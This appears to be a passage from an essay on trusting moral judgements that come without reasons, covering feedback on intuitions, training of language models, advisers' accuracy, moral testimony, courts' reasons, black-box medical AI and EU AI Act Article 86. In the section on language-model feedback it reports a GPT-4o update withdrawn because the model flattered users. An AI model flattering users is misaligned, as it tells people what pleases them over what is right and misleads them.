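Suppose a town council has to decide whether to bury waste that may poison wells in 200 years. No councillor has seen how such a decision turned out, and none will. The people at risk cannot complain, while the taxpayers who save money can vote. Kahneman and Klein call the feedback on professionals' long-term judgements "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", but the council gets none. Even if it could learn how many people fell ill, it would not learn how much that illness should have counted against lower taxes. People who decide how much to give to strangers abroad get slightly more feedback, since a charity can report what it did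 with the money, but they never hear from the people they did not help.

The councillors' intuitions may still be true, but experience gives little reason to trust them. Councillors who are good judges of what they owe their friends may not notice that this is a different task. Sauer's kind of training is more useful here than Railton's. The council can start from a case it understands, such as poisoning a neighbour's well, and ask whether a delay of 200 years makes any moral difference.

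### Feedback for language models

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers adjust the first model so that the second scores its answers higher.

This training meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions almost perfectly, but only for the skill of writing answers that raters approve of. Raters' preferences are fairly regular, and the model gets a vast amount of practice with an immediate score each time. If Anna asks a model whether to make her joke, the rater scores the advice without finding out how Ben took it, whereas a child who hits another child at least sees him cry.

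In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model flatter its users. OpenAI explained that it had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The model had learned roughly what pleased users, rather than which answers were right. The problem is worse for questions about future people, because the raters have never had useful feedback on such questions either and can pass on only their intuitions.

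In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using a list of written principles, and its choices replace some of the human ratings. This resembles Sauer's educated intuitions, since people do the reasoning first and training turns it into habit. The method could correct a prejudice that most raters share. But it adds no information about what happened to anyone, so the result can be only as good as the principles and the model's interpretation of them.

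In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses in training its Claude models. Anthropic writes that it cares less about Claude's ethical theorising than about its ethical practice, meaning its ability to act well in a particular situation. The company notes that many people with little interest in moral theory handle real situations wisely and skilfully. It wants Claude to be intuitively sensitive to many kinds of consideration and to weigh them quickly and sensibly, while still reasoning rigorously when it thinks explicitly about ethics. Mill might have recognised the practical man of good sense in this description, though he would have wanted more general principles.

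This describes what Anthropic hopes to produce, and the company acknowledges that its training may not work as intended. Researchers could check whether it has worked for some judgements by showing a model many real messages between friends, asking which ones hurt, and comparing its answers with what the recipients said privately afterwards. They could not run that test on the council's decision about the wells.

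## Whether a reliable judge still owes reasons

Suppose the governor follows Mansfield's advice and never explains his verdicts, but the colony has checked them for years, wherever it could, and found that he is nearly always right. People who think he still owes reasons usually say that reasons let others find his remaining mistakes, that they give people understanding, that a court owes them to whoever loses, or that they guide later cases.

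### Finding the remaining mistakes

A town can hire one of two advisers to settle moral disputes that have a yes-or-no answer. Ruth is right 95% of the time but gives no reasons, while Paul is right 85% of the time and gives reasons the town council can check.

Over 1,000 disputes, Ruth makes 50 mistakes and Paul makes 150. Suppose the council reverses Paul whenever it finds a fault in his reasons. Even if it never reverses a correct verdict, it must catch more than 100 of his mistakes, or over two-thirds, for the resulting verdicts to be more accurate than Ruth's.

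In practice the council will sometimes reverse correct verdicts, because people can give bad arguments for them. Let *c* be the share of Paul's mistakes that the council catches, and *f* the share of his correct verdicts that it reverses. Paul and the council together do better than Ruth only if 0.85(1 − *f*) + 0.15*c* > 0.95, that is, if *c* > 2/3 + 17*f*/3.

| Correct verdicts wrongly reversed | Share of mistakes the council must catch |
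|---|---|
| 0% | More than 67% |
| 1% | More than 72% |
| 2% | More than 78% |
| 5% | More than 95% |
| 6% | Impossible |

The share of mistakes a council must catch rises quickly because Paul gives far more correct verdicts, which it could wrongly overturn, than mistaken ones. A council might catch two-thirds of his mistakes if they were mostly slips in reading a ledger, but probably fewer if he tended to misjudge the importance of facts everyone could see. It may also find nothing wrong with his stated reasons when the real cause of the verdict was a prejudice he never mentioned.

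The town can also look for Ruth's mistakes without having her reasons. It can bring her the same dispute from both sides, or keep track of witnesses who later turn out to have lied. But if a new kind of dispute arises and she handles it badly, the town may need dozens of cases to notice, whereas Paul's reasons might show in the first case that he has misunderstood the new kind of dispute.

The town could also ask both of them. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree in 81.5% of disputes and be right in 99% of those. When they disagree, Ruth will be right 77% of the time. The council could read Paul's reasons only in the disputes where they disagree, and it would do better than by relying on Ruth alone if it picked the right side in more than 77% of them. So an adviser's reasons can be worth having even if he is less reliable than the one the town mainly trusts.

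### Understanding

The servant's son hears the governor rule for his mother. He knows how good the governor's record is, so he has good grounds for believing that the master wronged her, but he may have no idea why. If someone asks him whether the master would also have wronged her if she had left halfway through the harvest, he will have to ask the governor.

The philosopher Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that people should seek moral understanding, not just correct moral beliefs. She takes understanding to be the ability to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, a paper on her view, explains that she connects these abilities with virtue. A virtuous person is her own moral compass, whereas the son only has access to one.

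Deferring to someone else may also affect the moral worth of what people do. Boyd reports in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that Hills and Sarah McGrath both consider moral deference incompatible with morally worthy action. If the master pays only because the governor told him to, he does the right thing, but he isn't responding to the promise he broke. On Arpaly's reading, Huck does respond to what makes his action right, even though he has been taught that it is wrong.

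Richard Chappell agrees in a blog post, *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), that being told a moral truth gives a person knowledge at best, and that understanding is valuable in ways that knowledge is not. But he thinks this shows only that relying on others is often less than ideal, not that it is bad or that people would understand more if they ignored reliable advice. He seems right, since the son can accept the verdict today and work out the explanation later, and knowing the right answer may even help him find it.

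In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's conception of it is too narrow. She thinks Hills cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much. A woman whose own employer has cheated her may grasp something about the servant's case that she could not explain. On Sliwa's account, the experienced governor presumably does understand morality, even though he can't explain his verdicts.

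This helps the governor more than the son. Whichever philosopher is right about the governor, the son cannot yet tell right from wrong in new cases by himself, and a good explanation might help him learn. But he might just memorise "he broke a promise" without seeing what else follows from it.

*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) also discusses some philosophers' more sceptical worries that there is no moral knowledge, or that one person cannot pass it on to another. Neither is a good objection to a judge whose reliability everyone has granted. If the son knows that the governor is right 95% of the time, it is hard to see why he couldn't learn from the governor what is wrong. A more practical danger is that in a colony where everybody defers to the governor, nobody will be able to notice if his judgement declines.

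### What a court owes the loser

English courts have treated giving reasons as part of a judge's job. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), a trial judge had preferred one expert's evidence to another's without explaining why, and the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. It held that fairness requires judges to tell the parties, especially the loser, why they won or lost. Without reasons, the loser can't tell whether the judge made a mistake that would justify an appeal. The court added that having to give reasons makes judges think more carefully.

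The points about appeals and concentration concern accuracy, so they matter less if the judge is already very reliable. Fairness to the loser still matters then. Suppose the master owes the wages, and the governor tells him only to pay. The master can't tell whether the governor looked at his receipt or listened to what he said. Someone with power over him has taken his money and refused to justify it to him, and he could reasonably resent this even if he later accepted that the verdict was correct.

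Juries are the best counterexample. In England and the United States, juries send people to prison without giving reasons, and many people regard this as fair. In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a jury need not give reasons, as long as the accused can understand why it convicted him. The charges and the judge's questions to the jury may be enough. In Taxquet's case they were too vague, and the court found his trial unfair. So the loser may be entitled to an explanation, but it need not come from whoever made the decision.

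Reasons also show little respect for the loser if they are false. A governor who rules against the master because he detests him, but writes an opinion about promises, has misled him. The experienced governor, by contrast, can't give his real reasons because he doesn't know them. He could still tell the master what question he was deciding, what evidence he had considered, and that he didn't believe the master's account of the payment. This would not fully justify the verdict, but the master would know what he had to challenge.

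How much an explanation matters depends on how much accuracy we must give up to get one. If Ruth and Paul were criminal judges who were wrong as often about innocent defendants as about guilty ones, an innocent defendant would have a 5% chance of conviction before Ruth and a 15% chance before Paul. Most defendants would surely choose Ruth and do without the explanation.

### Guidance for later cases

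Other masters also want to know how to avoid losing in court. Suppose the servant had a promise of wages, a written contract, a finished job and children to feed. If the governor finds for her without giving reasons, the other masters can't tell which of these facts she needed to win. A rule requiring one or more of the four could take 15 forms, and the verdict fits them all. The governor could single one out by saying that she won because the master had promised her wages and she had finished the job.

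Four more verdicts would achieve the same thing, if each concerned a case that lacked only one of the four facts, and a different one each time. But disputes don't arise so conveniently, and by the time the right four have come to court, several masters may have broken a rule they had no way of knowing.

A wrong reason can do more harm than none because it may affect people beyond the two in the case. If the governor correctly rules for the servant but says she wins because she has children to feed, other judges may rule against the next servant because she has none. This is probably the best argument for Mansfield's advice that a governor who judges well but explains badly should give no reasons.

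We can do without reasons much more easily when the judge is a language model, because anybody can ask it about the four variations within a minute. Its answers will be useful guidance only if they stay the same when somebody rewords the cases.

### Who gets to question an intuition

When we grant that the governor is reliable, we also assume that somebody has assessed him fairly. If every judge on the appeal court owns a large estate, a governor who favours masters may have an excellent record on appeal.

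Jaggar and Tobin (2024), in *Can Intuitions Justify Moral Claims?*, make a related criticism of how philosophers have used moral intuitions. They think that intuitions are indispensable to moral reasoning, but that these can serve as evidence only after people have selected and refined them by just methods. They object to three ways in which philosophers have chosen which intuitions to trust:

- **Self-evidence.** The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore greeted disagreement with a gasp of incredulity. He had consulted a small circle of friends about what is good in life, and had not asked the servants.
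- **Analogy.** Peter Singer compares giving to the global poor with saving a child from drowning in a shallow pond. Scott Wisor objects that the comparison leaves out the institutions involved and the poor's own agency, and so makes people think they can help without knowing much.
- **Expertise.** Hastings Rashdall, a distinguished Oxford philosopher, thought hardly anyone would hesitate to sacrifice the well-being of countless Chinese and Black people so that a much smaller number of white people could live a "higher life".

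Jaggar and Tobin base their own proposal on a comparison with science. Scientists get more reliable results when more people can suggest and criticise hypotheses. They argue that moral reasoning is likewise more reliable when everyone affected can take part, because people have different experiences and can expose each other's prejudices. For example, white abolitionists could see the physical cruelty of slavery, but it took Black abolitionists to draw attention to how it deprived people of autonomy, dignity and respect.

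Inviting everyone to speak isn't enough, because listeners may not believe them. Jaggar and Tobin point out that healthcare providers routinely discount women's reports of pain. They therefore want democratic reasoning to include ways to correct for domination. One possibility is to give extra weight on particular questions to people whose social position lets them see what others miss.

This is a good argument for having servants as well as masters assess the governor's record. But the claim that intuitions are evidence *only* after such a process is too strong. A slave who sees that slavery is wrong has evidence of it before anyone lets her speak. Jaggar and Tobin themselves say that the intuitions of people with less power can be a clue that something is unjust, and a clue is a kind of evidence. People must also rely on some moral intuitions to decide which methods are just. The comparison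 with science only partly supports their claim about reliability, because an experiment can refute a theory that everyone in the discussion believes.

Their argument also counts against requiring explicit reasons. They note that unjust conditions can leave some groups without the words to express what they mean. Women objected to sexual harassment long before activists named it in the 1970s. Before then, a court that listened only to well-stated reasons would have heard mostly from the women's employers.

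### Trusting an opaque machine

Philosophers of medicine have debated whether to trust a machine that gives no usable reasons. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that doctors can be justified in believing the results of a black box (a system whose workings people cannot follow) if it is reliable, and that more transparency is not always necessary. They call this view computational reliabilism.

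The view applies Goldman's theory to software but also requires somebody to have evidence that the software is reliable. Durán and Nico Formanek had set out four kinds of evidence in 2018: checks against known results, tests of whether small changes disrupt the system, its history of success and failure, and expert knowledge. This should largely satisfy BonJour, since such evidence gives a doctor the reason for trust that Norman lacked.

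Alex John London made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies moods. They trust these drugs because patients who take them do better. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, verifying that something works can matter more than explaining how.

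Critics reply that being entitled to believe a result is different from being entitled to act on it. In *Durán & Jongsma*, a summary for students, Michels (2024) explains the objection that a doctor who takes moral responsibility for a diagnosis must be able to give reasons for it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also stress the gap between belief and action, which Durán and Jongsma had acknowledged. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a patient will die within a month. Her doctor may be entitled to believe it, but whether to stop treatment depends largely on what the patient wants. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list as one of their critics' main concerns that reliability may be necessary but not sufficient for trust.

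A good record may also fail to carry over to a new setting. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a system to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, then tried it on X-rays from other hospitals, where it did significantly worse in three of five comparisons. Their software could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, so it may have relied partly on differences between hospitals rather than signs of disease. Software that has performed well at one hospital may therefore need testing again at another.

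Extending the argument from medicine to morality is harder, because moral judgements are harder to check. A patient can report whether aspirin has relieved her headache, and later tests can confirm a case of pneumonia. A moral adviser's record has to come mostly from easy cases with agreed answers, and Jaggar and Tobin would ask who had agreed on them. Even a small change of subject can matter, as Libert and colleagues found when they moved models from one simulated job to another.

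Durán and Jongsma were writing about medicine, so none of this refutes them. Their approach would suit a model that settles one familiar kind of dispute, such as who should pay for a damaged fence, if people kept checking its verdicts against agreed ones. But even many correct verdicts about fences would be almost no evidence that the model could judge what people owe to future generations.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

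The European Union has made explanations a legal right for some decisions that rely on AI. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets it out, a person can ask for an explanation if all of these conditions hold:

1. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, has made a decision about the person on the basis of the system's output.
2. The system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and assisting judges. Systems for critical infrastructure are on the list, but the right does not cover them.
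3. The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Other laws can restrict this right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an opinion article arguing that the right may have little practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent right.

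The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left Article 86 unchanged, so it applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the amendment moved the start of the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. It contains no rule on how Article 86 works in the meantime, and a company could argue that nobody can use the right until then. The Act will generally apply to systems already on the market by that date only if their design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

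Supporters of the right to an explanation mostly see it as a way to find and correct errors. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without knowing the reasons for them. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) similarly states that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

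Article 86 does not explicitly require anyone to show what went on inside the model. Suppose a bank employee refuses an applicant a loan after the bank's system gives her a low score. The bank might explain that the score was one of three factors and that her irregular income counted against her, which would let her correct a mistake about her income. But if the system had lowered her score because of her postcode, and the bank didn't know this, its explanation could be sincere and still omit the cause.

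The right also doesn't cover most moral advice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report her brother to the police makes the decision herself, so Article 86 doesn't require the deployer to explain it to her, though she can ask the chatbot for its reasons.
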